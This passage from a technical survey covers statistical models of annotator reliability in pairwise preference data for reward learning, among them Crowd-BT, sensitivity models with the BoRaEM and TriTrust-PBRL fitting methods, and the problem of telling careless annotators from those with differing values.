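Crowd-BT is a correctness model: each annotator reports the true preference with a fixed probability. In a sensitivity model, the error rate depends on how far apart the items are. The model multiplies the score difference $d$ between items $i$ and $j$ by a coefficient $\alpha_k$ for annotator $k$:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma(\alpha_k d)$$

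A coefficient of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with a coefficient of 0.4 responds to a gap of 10 as an annotator with a coefficient of 1 responds to a gap of 4, so they choose almost at random when the gap is small but still pick the better item reliably when it is large. An annotator with a coefficient of 0 guesses at random. One with a negative coefficient tends to pick the worse item, and does so more often as the gap grows.

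### Poor eyesight and lapses of attention

At a gap of 3, an annotator with a quality of 0.8 in the correctness model looks the same as one with a coefficient of 0.4 in the sensitivity model. At larger gaps they differ. These are their chances of choosing the item with the higher score:

| Annotator | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness model, $\eta_k = 0.8$ | 64% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
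| Sensitivity model, $\alpha_k = 0.4$ | 60% | 77% | 88% | 98% |

The correctness model suits annotators whose attention lapses, and the sensitivity model suits those who pay attention but can't see fine differences. For example, a layperson comparing two explanations of a tax rule may miss a wrong threshold, but will notice if one explanation is about a different tax.

The two models give identical probabilities when an annotator's quality is 1, 0.5 or 0, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1, 0 or −1 respectively. They are also hard to tell apart on close comparisons, where both probabilities are roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} + cd/4$, with $c = 2\eta_k - 1$ in the quality model and $c = \alpha_k$ in the coefficient model. Only comparisons with a clear winner show which model fits better.

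The choice of model matters most when a decent annotator mislabels an easy pair. Suppose the annotator with a coefficient of 0.4 misclicks at a gap of 10. The sensitivity model gives that label a probability of 1.8%, so the misclick pushes the estimated coefficient down as hard as 55 correct labels at the same gap push it up. It also pulls on the score gap with a strength of 0.39. In the correctness model with a quality of 0.8, that pull is only about 0.0001, because that model allows for mistakes even on easy pairs.

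### From noisy impressions to a coefficient

The sensitivity model has its roots in psychology. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare two things by forming a noisy impression of each and picking the one that seems better. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, let the amount of noise differ between annotators. Annotator $k$'s impression of item $i$ is

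$$z_{ki} = s_i + \frac{\varepsilon_{ki}}{\alpha_k}$$

where $s_i$ is the item's score and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is random noise. An annotator with a coefficient of 0.4 therefore has noise 2.5 times as large as one with a coefficient of 1. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms is logistic, and the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is exactly $\sigma(\alpha_k d)$. Normally distributed noise gives a very similar curve.

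Noise alone doesn't make an annotator choose the worse item more often than the better one, so negative coefficients need a separate explanation. Jin and colleagues assume that an adversarial annotator sees each score $s_i$ as $C - s_i$ for some constant $C$, which has the same effect as a negative coefficient.

They object that Crowd-BT adds a random reversal on top of the noise already in the Bradley-Terry model, and that this doesn't extend naturally to rankings of three or more items. A model based on noisy impressions extends easily, because the annotator just sorts the impressions.

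In their simulations, modeling annotators at all improved the ranking much more than the choice of annotator model did. They simulated 20 items and nine annotators, three with a coefficient of 2.5 and six with 0.25. Kendall's tau with the true ranking was 0.671 for Bradley-Terry, 0.764 for Crowd-BT and 0.769 for the sensitivity model. When a third of the annotators had negative coefficients, the figures were 0.323, 0.742 and 0.766. The simulated annotators followed the sensitivity model, which should have given that model an advantage.

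The differences on real data were tiny. In one test, 199 people compared the populations of 15 countries, which form 105 pairs. The reported Kendall's tau values imply that Bradley-Terry ordered 92 pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the sensitivity model 94.

### An EM algorithm with an artificial hidden variable

A sensitivity model is harder to fit than a Bradley-Terry model because the coefficients and the scores multiply each other. Finding the best values of either is easy if the other is fixed, but the joint problem can have several local solutions. Jin and colleagues take small steps on the scores and the coefficients in turn. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives an EM algorithm, BoRaEM, that needs no step size.

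EM needs a hidden variable. In the Dawid-Skene model this is the true label, but the sensitivity model has no hidden labels. Shejole and colleagues therefore add an artificial variable $\omega_i$ to each comparison, drawn from a distribution called Pólya-Gamma. It stands for nothing about the annotator or the items, but it simplifies the algebra. Let $d_i$ be the winner's score minus the loser's in comparison $i$, and let $u_i = \alpha_k d_i$. Given $\omega_i$, the log-likelihood of the comparison is, up to a constant,

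$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\omega_i u_i^2$$

This is a quadratic function, which is easy to maximize. The E-step replaces $\omega_i$ with its expected value under the current estimates:

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(u_i/2)}{2u_i}$$

The value is 0.25 when $u_i = 0$ and falls to 0.05 when $u_i = 10$. With the scores held fixed, the M-step then sets each annotator's coefficient to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

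where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons. A label that agrees with the current scores adds its gap to the numerator, and a label that contradicts them subtracts it. With the coefficients held fixed, the best scores solve a system of linear equations. The M-step alternates between these two updates until they settle, and then the next E-step begins.

Suppose Dana judges 20 pairs, each with a gap of 2, and picks the higher-scoring item 16 times. The numerator is $16 \times 2 - 4 \times 2 = 24$. If her coefficient starts at 1, then $\kappa_i = 0.19$ for every pair and the first update gives 0.79. With the scores unchanged, the next two updates give 0.72 and 0.70, and the estimate settles at 0.69. With that coefficient, the model predicts that she picks the higher-scoring item 80% of the time when the gap is 2.

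Shejole and colleagues prove that every local solution of the M-step is close to the best one, but the conditions are so demanding that their experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The number of comparisons has to grow with the number of annotators times the number of items. In their largest real dataset, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons. The theorem also assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even a perfect annotator picks the better item at most 55% of the time.

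### Large gains with spammers, small gains without

Shejole and colleagues first simulated 500 annotators comparing 100 items, with the annotators' coefficients spread evenly from −1 to 1. Bradley-Terry did poorly however many labels it had. Crowd-BT and both sensitivity methods did well, and BoRaEM held up better than Crowd-BT below 4,000 labels, or eight per annotator. Another simulation kept the total at 25,000 labels and varied the number of annotators from 500 to 8,000. Every method got worse as the labels per annotator fell from 50 to about three, and Crowd-BT deteriorated much faster than BoRaEM.

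They then used two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 annotators judged which of two faces belonged to the older person, in 250,249 comparisons. The other was a slightly smaller version of the reading-difficulty data from the Crowd-BT study. The methods ordered these shares of pairs correctly:

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
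| Sensitivity model, Jin and colleagues' fitting | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Sensitivity model, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, modeling annotators adds at most 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed gold questions with large age gaps, which left few bad annotators. Crowd-BT performs best on the reading data, but Jin and colleagues had found their own model slightly ahead of it on nearly the same comparisons, so the order seems to depend on implementation details. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 6.6 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

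The gains became substantial when Shejole and colleagues added spammers to FaceAge, up to 44% of all annotators and so always a minority. Some spammers chose at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed their answers. Bradley-Terry's accuracy dropped sharply. The sensitivity models did best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

### Expertise that varies by subject

A single coefficient per annotator can't describe a nurse who judges medical answers well and legal answers badly. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, an early paper on this problem, lets an annotator's accuracy on ordinary labels depend on the item. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) does the same for comparisons by replacing the coefficient $\alpha_k$ with a function of the pair, $\alpha_k(i,j)$.

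That work used expertise functions specified in advance. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model by Czempin and colleagues (2025) that learns the expertise and a neural reward together. Its coefficients depend on the situation the annotator is judging and can't be negative. Czempin and colleagues choose among versions of the trained model by testing them on a trusted subset of the labels, so the method needs some labels of known quality.

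Subject-dependent expertise also makes it harder to separate the annotators from the items. If everyone's choices between legal answers are close to 50-50, the annotators may know no law, or the answers may be about equally good. Halving every annotator's legal coefficient and doubling every gap between legal answers leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore learn from the labels that one annotator is better at law than another, but not how good the crowd is at law, unless something connects the legal answers to answers on other subjects.

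Another approach is to predict the coefficient from what is known about the annotator. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write it as

$$\alpha(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x)$$

where $x$ holds facts such as age or education, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of those facts, and $\gamma$ is a vector to be estimated. Because annotators with similar backgrounds share the same few parameters, the method can give an estimate even for someone with very few labels. The drawback is that a careful and a careless annotator with the same background get the same coefficient.

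### Scale and direction

In all sensitivity models, the probabilities depend only on the product $\alpha_k d$, so doubling every score and halving every coefficient leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. The scale therefore has to be fixed by convention. Shejole and colleagues set the root-mean-square score to 1. TriTrust-PBRL, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, sets the largest coefficient to 1 in absolute value.

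A coefficient of 0.4 is therefore a relative measure. Under the second convention, it means the annotator is 40% as sensitive as the most sensitive annotator in the same dataset, who may not be very reliable. The reward's scale affects the policy because of the KL penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$.

Getting the sign of the scores wrong does more harm than getting their scale wrong. As in Crowd-BT, every solution has a mirror image that fits the labels equally well. In this model, the mirror image reverses the sign of every score and coefficient. A policy trained on it would learn to do the opposite of what developers want, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

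Each method resolves this with an assumption or outside information. Czempin and colleagues rule out negative coefficients, much as BBQ rules out qualities below 0.5. In the model of Liu, Lu and Sun, the known term $\psi_0(x)$ fixes both scale and direction. If $\psi_0(x) = 1$, for example, an annotator for whom $\psi(x)$ is zero has a coefficient of 1. Gold questions supply outside evidence of the direction, and five per annotator were enough in the Crowd-BT simulations. Shejole and colleagues use no gold questions. In their first simulation, positive and negative coefficients were balanced on average, so the direction presumably came from the starting values or the prior on the coefficients.

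TriTrust-PBRL relies on a reliable majority. It learns a reward for simulated robots from comparisons of their movements, and its loss shows how a majority sets the direction. Let $y = 1$ if annotator $k$ preferred the first item in a pair and $y = 0$ otherwise. With the reward held fixed, training moves the coefficient in the direction of

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\,y - \sigma(\alpha_k d)\,\big]\, d$$

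summed over that annotator's comparisons. At $\alpha_k = 0$, a label that agrees with the current reward pushes the coefficient up by half the size of the gap, and a label that disagrees pushes it down by the same amount. A reliable annotator's coefficient therefore rises, and that of someone who reverses every answer falls below zero. A guesser's labels cancel out on average. If the current reward is upside down, the same formula raises the coefficients of the adversarial annotators and lowers those of the honest ones.

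TriTrust-PBRL avoids this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere. Every $d$ is then zero, so the coefficients initially have zero gradient. The reward does have a gradient, and each label has equal weight in it, so the majority of labels determines the direction of the first update. Once the reward has a rough direction, the coefficients begin to separate, which reinforces that direction. Because the first step weights labels equally, annotators who give more labels have more influence on it.

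Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons with a known true reward. They ran each mixture of four annotators 200 times and counted how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

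With a large random start, the early coefficients follow whichever annotators happen to agree with the random reward. When most annotators were reliable, a starting reward with typical gaps of up to 0.5, roughly what an ordinary network has before training, still gave the right direction at least 92% of the time. With ten annotators and a zero start, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs if reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and guessers made little difference. It failed when most annotators were reversed.

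The TriTrust-PBRL experiments also simulated annotators who reversed each answer with a probability of 25% or 50%. These are exactly Crowd-BT annotators with qualities of 0.75 and 0.5. TriTrust-PBRL gave them coefficients near zero or slightly positive, so it largely ignored them. Ignoring the annotator with quality 0.5 is correct because those answers are random, but the annotator with quality 0.75 is right three times in four on clear comparisons and so provides useful information.

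### How annotators become comparable

Even after we fix the scale and direction, the data may not show how reliable one annotator is relative to another. Suppose Ana compares only essays A and B, and Ben compares only C and D. Ana picks A 73% of the time, and Ben picks C 60% of the time. Ben may be less sensitive than Ana, or C and D may be closer in quality than A and B. We can't tell which, however many times they repeat their judgments.

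Hosseini and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to rule this out. First, a chain of comparisons by annotators with nonzero coefficients must connect every item to every other. Second, a chain must connect the annotators, where each annotator and the next have both judged some pair of items whose scores differ. The scores and coefficients are then determined up to a constant added to all scores and the joint rescaling above, including the change of sign.

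The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose Ana prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Her product $\alpha_k d$ is 1 for both pairs, so it must be 2 for A against C. If Ben has judged only A against C and picks A 73% of the time, his product is 1, and he is half as sensitive as Ana. We can compare their sensitivities even though they have never judged the same pair, because their comparisons form a loop. This helps explain how Crowd-BT could recover annotator qualities in simulations where no pair appeared twice.

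The result also assumes that we know each probability exactly, as if every annotator had judged every pair infinitely many times. In real data, some items may not be linked by any chain of comparisons. Jin and colleagues use the same virtual item as Crowd-BT in that case, so the regularization, not the labels, determines the relative positions of the unconnected groups.

Preference data for language models fail the first condition by design. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons leads from an answer about tax to an answer about cooking. Most answers also appear in only one comparison.

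### One label per pair

A reward function that generalizes can make it possible to compare annotators who have no prompts or answers in common. Suppose the reward depends only on the number of correct facts in an answer. Ana judges 100 pairs in which one answer has one more correct fact, and she picks that answer 73% of the time. Ben judges 100 pairs of the same kind, with different prompts and answers, and picks the answer with the extra fact 60% of the time. Ben's coefficient is then about 0.4 times Ana's. The comparison is possible because the reward function gives one extra fact the same value in both sets of pairs.

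A neural reward does the same with features that it learns. All annotators' labels train the same network, so fitting Ana's comparisons also changes the scores of the answers that Ben judged. In the TriTrust-PBRL simulations, each annotator labeled 256 pairs that no other annotator saw, and the method still separated reliable, guessing and reversed annotators. Hosseini and colleagues say that sharing a network helps the optimization but doesn't prove that the coefficients are identifiable. Liu, Lu and Sun have a proof that covers answers that appear only once, but it requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the starting values to be close to the truth.

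The accuracy of the estimates then depends on the accuracy of the reward function. If one extra fact matters less in Ben's pairs than in Ana's and the reward function misses this difference, Ben looks less sensitive than he is. If the network can't detect factual errors, an expert who rejects fluent but wrong answers will keep disagreeing with its predictions, which lowers the expert's coefficient. The expert's labels then have less influence on the network, so it is harder for the network to learn to detect those errors. The TriTrust-PBRL simulations couldn't show this problem because the learned reward had the same mathematical form as the true one.

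A network can also be too flexible. If it memorizes the label of every pair, all labels agree with the reward and every annotator's coefficient rises, even if the annotator was guessing. One way to check for this is to hold out some of each annotator's labels and measure how well the reward predicts them.

### What 20 labels can show

Suppose now that we know the scores exactly and want to estimate only one annotator's coefficient. For this case, the information formula of Liu, Lu and Sun reduces to $p(1-p)d^2$ per label, where $p = \sigma(\alpha_k d)$. The standard error is approximately

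$$\text{SE}(\hat\alpha_k) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i^2}}$$

Dana got 16 of 20 pairs right at a gap of 2, so her estimated coefficient is 0.69. Each label contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 4 = 0.64$ to the Fisher information, so the total is 12.8 and the standard error is 0.28. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 1.24. Dana would pick the better item at that gap 57% of the time at the bottom of this range, barely more often than by guessing, and 92% of the time at the top.

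The precision also depends on which pairs she gets. For a true coefficient of 0.69 and 20 labels:

| Gap in every pair | Expected accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 3.5 | 92% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.72 |

As in Crowd-BT, close pairs provide little information about an annotator's coefficient. Here very easy pairs also provide little, because almost everyone with a positive coefficient gets them right. The most informative pairs are those the annotator gets right about 92% of the time. Even if all 20 pairs are of this kind, the standard error is about a third of the coefficient, and reducing it to a tenth would take about 230 such labels. For the median annotator in Community Alignment, who has 67 comparisons, the standard error is at least 18% of the coefficient. Splitting those comparisons evenly over five subjects to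 estimate a coefficient for each raises this minimum to about 42%.

There is also an 18% chance that an annotator gets all 20 of these ideal pairs right, which makes the estimated coefficient infinite.

In practice we have to estimate the scores too, which adds uncertainty. In a simulation by Liu, Lu and Sun with three reward parameters and two sensitivity parameters, the 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 1.26 after 600 comparisons, although all five true values lay between 0.25 and 0.5. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but they were too wide to be of much use.

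A common remedy is to pull each annotator's estimate toward the average. If annotators' coefficients average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best compromise for Dana is about 0.84, roughly halfway between her own estimate and the average. *PEBS* (Raj) applies this kind of shrinkage to ratings instead of comparisons, adjusting for how each person in PRISM uses the scale. This reduced prediction error on each person's held-out ratings by 8.6% relative to using the same adjustment for everyone.

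Reliability estimates may be better at ranking annotators than at measuring how reliable each one is. *REALM* (2026) estimates a single expertise value per annotator from ordinary labels, without gold answers. It ranked simulated annotators correctly in all 15 tests. The best annotator's true expertise was 0.9, which *REALM* estimated at between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with more than two options, but at 0.28 on a task with only two, as in a preference comparison.

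## Unreliable annotators and annotators with different values

Every model discussed so far assumes that each comparison has one true preference and that an annotator who reports a different one has made an error. Dawid-Skene represents the true preference as a hidden label, while Crowd-BT and the sensitivity models represent it with a single set of scores that all annotators share. The assumption is reasonable when only one answer gives the right dose of a medicine, but much less so when the answers differ in length, tone or politics.

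### Six prefer brief answers, four prefer thorough ones

Suppose ten annotators compare brief answers with thorough ones. Six always prefer the brief answer, four always prefer the thorough one, and none of them makes a labeling mistake.

The majority vote marks the brief answer as correct every time, so the single-accuracy Dawid-Skene model starts the six annotators who prefer brief answers at 100% accuracy and the other four at 0%. If we limit the accuracies to between 1% and 99%, each of the six votes has a weight of 4.6 and each of the four has −4.6. The negative weights reverse the four votes, so the model treats a 6–4 split as unanimous. Crowd-BT gives the four a quality near 0, which also reverses their labels, and a sensitivity model gives them a negative coefficient. BBQ can't reverse labels, so it treats the four as guessers and ignores their votes.

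The reverse explanation, in which four annotators are reliable and six report the opposite, fits the labels equally well. The models' estimates agree with the majority only because the models start from the majority's view.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would fit a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of the brief answer, because $\sigma(0.41) = 0.6$. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$. If both start equally likely, the policy gives the brief answer 60% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. Strong optimization therefore makes the policy give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest and there is no reliability model. A reliability model makes this worse, because once it has reversed the minority's labels, no data limits the gap. With a gap of 5, the policy gives the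 brief answer 99% of the time even at $\tau = 1$.

The model can also misuse labels on questions where everyone agrees. Suppose half the comparisons are about length and the other half compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and all ten annotators choose the correct answer. The four annotators in the minority on length then match the majority half the time, so their weight is 0 and the model ignores them on factual comparisons too. If three quarters of the comparisons are about length, their estimated accuracy is 25%, and the model treats their correct factual labels as evidence for the wrong answer.

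Yet the factual comparisons distinguish the four from people who misread the scale, because those people would get the factual comparisons wrong. A single number per annotator averages over both kinds of comparison and loses this information.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority that gave different answers on some of the 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related models recovered the majority's answers well, but got more of the minority's answers wrong as the share of contested items grew. Competence estimates from one of these models, MACE, correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own answers. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers may mistake good annotators who disagree for bad ones.

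There is some evidence that real dissenters aren't just careless. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators highlight the words that led them to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared these highlights on posts where annotators disagreed over whether the text was hateful or only offensive. On a scale where 1 means identical highlights, the overlap was 0.59 between annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 between those who chose the same one. The dissenters had apparently read the same words and judged them differently, which suggests they were paying attention, although some may have misunderstood the guidelines.

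A forced choice can also create a disagreement where people would have accepted both answers. An assistant asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. *Hidden Consensus* had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers per prompt was acceptable. At least two answers won majority approval on 79% of the 107 prompts. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting them at random at that rate would have given about 80%, so the 79% doesn't show that people applied different cultural standards. Their written reasons are better evidence of different standards.

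### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

"Reliability" can mean agreement with other annotators, agreement with oneself when a question comes up again, or accuracy against a known answer. Take a large crowd in which 60% prefer brief answers and 40% prefer thorough ones, and in which everyone knows the facts. Add one person who guesses and one who always picks the answer on the left. On average, they would score as follows:

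| Annotator | Agreement with others about length | Agreement with self on repeats | Accuracy on factual gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers brief answers | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers thorough answers | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left answer | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If we measure reliability by agreement with other annotators, the guesser looks more reliable than the careful annotator who prefers thorough answers. Agreement rates can show that an annotator is in the minority, but not why.

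Checking whether annotators give the same answer when a question is repeated separates those who disagree with the majority from those who guess. But annotators who always pick the left answer will also agree with themselves perfectly, unless the repeated question swaps the two sides. Annotators with a stable false belief will pass the check too, and people can answer consistently while interpreting the question differently from each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, so they suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

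Accuracy on gold questions shows whether an annotator who disagrees with the others can judge facts, but not whether thorough answers are better than brief ones. A gold question about length would only test whether the annotator shares the question writer's taste.

A low reliability estimate may also come from having too few labels, rather than from the annotator's skill or values. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that most estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.8, with a tail below 0.4. Most annotators in that tail had labeled too few examples for a stable estimate.

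Asking annotators for their reasons can help where scores can't. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels for a language task, then judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. This exposed errors that had looked like differences of opinion. After peers rejected some labels, an average of 1.28 different labels per item remained, so some items still had more than one defensible answer. However, peers may also reject an unusual but legitimate view.

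### How often people contradict themselves

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked 16 people to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four language tasks, 50 from each, and were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. People repeated their own label 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 67% of the time.

When people labeled language as "offensive" or "not offensive", they agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time and with another person's labels 68.3% of the time. If everyone held the same opinions and made mistakes equally often, these two rates would be equal, so differences of opinion need to explain only the six-point gap. If the mistakes are random, two people would hold opposite opinions on about one item in eight, and most of the observed disagreement would come from individuals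 labeling inconsistently.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort items by how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the item should be subjective. If they do neither, it should be ambiguous or badly labeled. As a check, two researchers read and classified the items, but their classifications didn't explain the agreement rates, and the two often disagreed with each other. Self-consistency can help detect guessing, but nobody has yet shown that it can identify legitimate disagreement.

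Ghafouri and colleagues studied the question with data meant for training AI systems. Besides PRISM, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) targets prompts that people are likely to disagree about. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One annotator rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

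To study the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They had language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and computed for annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings picked at random}}$$

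A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The headline figure of 18.6% seems to include verdicts that flipped because the more consistent annotators were removed. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some close votes.

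The measure is also open to question because it doesn't compare repeated answers. Someone who rates a question about protecting medical records 5 for harm and a request to steal them 95 has a high variance within the privacy theme, but is judging carefully. The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, so removing them may correct an error or exclude people with a more permissive view. We can't tell which from the ratio.

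The annotators' ratios formed a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad annotators, and demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences. In the fitted model, differences between annotators accounted for about 11% of the remaining variance and differences between themes for about 51%. Abercrombie and colleagues likewise found little spread between people, with the most consistent person repeating 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. If contradictions depend more on the topic than on the person, a single weight per annotator corrects little of the problem, and clearer questions may help more. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

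### What the annotators are there to do

Whether developers should give a dissenting annotator less weight depends on why they asked for the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

When annotators extend the designers' judgment, they apply it to cases the designers have no time to decide. Reliability then means agreement with the designers, which the designers' gold questions measure directly, so weighting by reliability is justified. OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that it was aligning the model to the team's own preferences, and it screened labelers partly by their agreement with the researchers. Coyne puts writing style largely in this category, because companies have a legitimate say in how their products sound.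 If the designers want brief answers, the four annotators who prefer thorough ones are applying the wrong standard, and a low weight is appropriate, though it would be simpler to tell them what the designers want.

Annotators may instead provide evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is correct. Weighting annotators is justified here too, if the weights reflect their accuracy. Agreement with other annotators is a good substitute for accuracy only if most of them are usually right.

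If the question is which answer people prefer, a 60–40 split among annotators is itself the finding. A pollster may reweight respondents to match the population, but wouldn't give a respondent less weight for disagreeing with the majority. Removing annotators who guess still makes sense, because a guess isn't evidence of anyone's preference. If annotators are instead asked what most people would find offensive, they are making a prediction. Some people predict better than others, so it is reasonable to weight annotators by accuracy.

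In the authority role, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects, much as a small legislature would. Coyne suggests this role for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. Weighting annotators by their agreement with others would undermine this role, because their votes count on the basis of whom they represent. A majority may still decide a question, but the annotators who were outvoted weren't wrong and shouldn't have less influence on the next one.

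Instructions often don't specify whose standards annotators should apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether to use the company's standards, the community's or their own. Annotators who choose different standards can look unreliable even when each follows a sensible reading of the task. Coyne also warns of companies that present a model as reflecting the public's judgment while keeping control over which judgments count, which can make them appear less responsible for the model's behavior than they are.

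Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities and handling each according to its role. Developers could then estimate annotators' reliability from factual comparisons and apply that estimate only to factual comparisons, which they can't do when annotators give a single judgment of which answer is better overall.

### Giving each group its own reward

Another response is to drop the assumption of a single true preference but keep the idea of reliability. *NUTMEG* gives each item a true label for each group of annotators. An annotator either reports their group's label or answers out of habit, regardless of the item. If the ten annotators are sorted into the right two groups, this model can count all of them as reliable.

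Recovering the answers of a smaller group takes more labels per item. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover, with 92% accuracy, the answers of a group making up 30% of annotators, but a group making up 10% would require more than 15. The model also requires information about which group each annotator belongs to. On real data, Ivey and colleagues used annotators' age, gender, race and education. This improved predictions of how polite people would find a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because people within the same demographic group disagreed about it so much.

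Other methods try to infer the groups from the labels. This is impossible if the data contain only pairwise comparisons and don't record which ones came from the same person. A 60–40 split in favor of brief answers could mean that 60% of people always prefer them, or that everyone prefers them 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A ranking of three answers contains three comparisons from the same person, so it shows which preferences go together. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of groups to such rankings. Annotator IDs should also help, because they link one person's separate comparisons.

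Unlinked comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer brief answers, with a reward gap (brief minus thorough) of 1.79, and 30% strongly prefer thorough ones, with a gap of −9.21. Brief answers then win 60% of the comparisons, although the average gap is −1.5, which favors thorough answers. Brief answers would also win 60% if everyone had a gap of 0.41. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always come close to the average reward of two annotators if it doesn't know who gave which label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that training one policy on the average reward requires information about the annotators.

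Some models represent the reward of each answer as a distribution with a mean and a variance. They have a similar problem, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fixes the scale with two coarse quality labels.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits several weighted reward functions without trying to recover the true groups. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score an answer higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. For the ten annotators, a function that favors brief answers with a weight of 0.6 and one that favors thorough answers with a weight of 0.4 would match exactly. Each function is used to train a separate policy, and the system can show users several answers,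 let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. The method doesn't need annotator IDs, but it needs an estimate of how people split on each pair, and a single label is a very poor estimate.

Halpern and colleagues recognize that one of the functions could represent an extreme view. They show how to remove functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best available function does, while keeping the overall match reasonably close. This brings back part of the original problem, because the method can remove a view for being rare. If two groups always disagree and the cutoff is four times the lowest possible disagreement rate, the method would remove the smaller group's view whenever that group is less than a fifth of the population, whether the view is dangerous or merely unusual.

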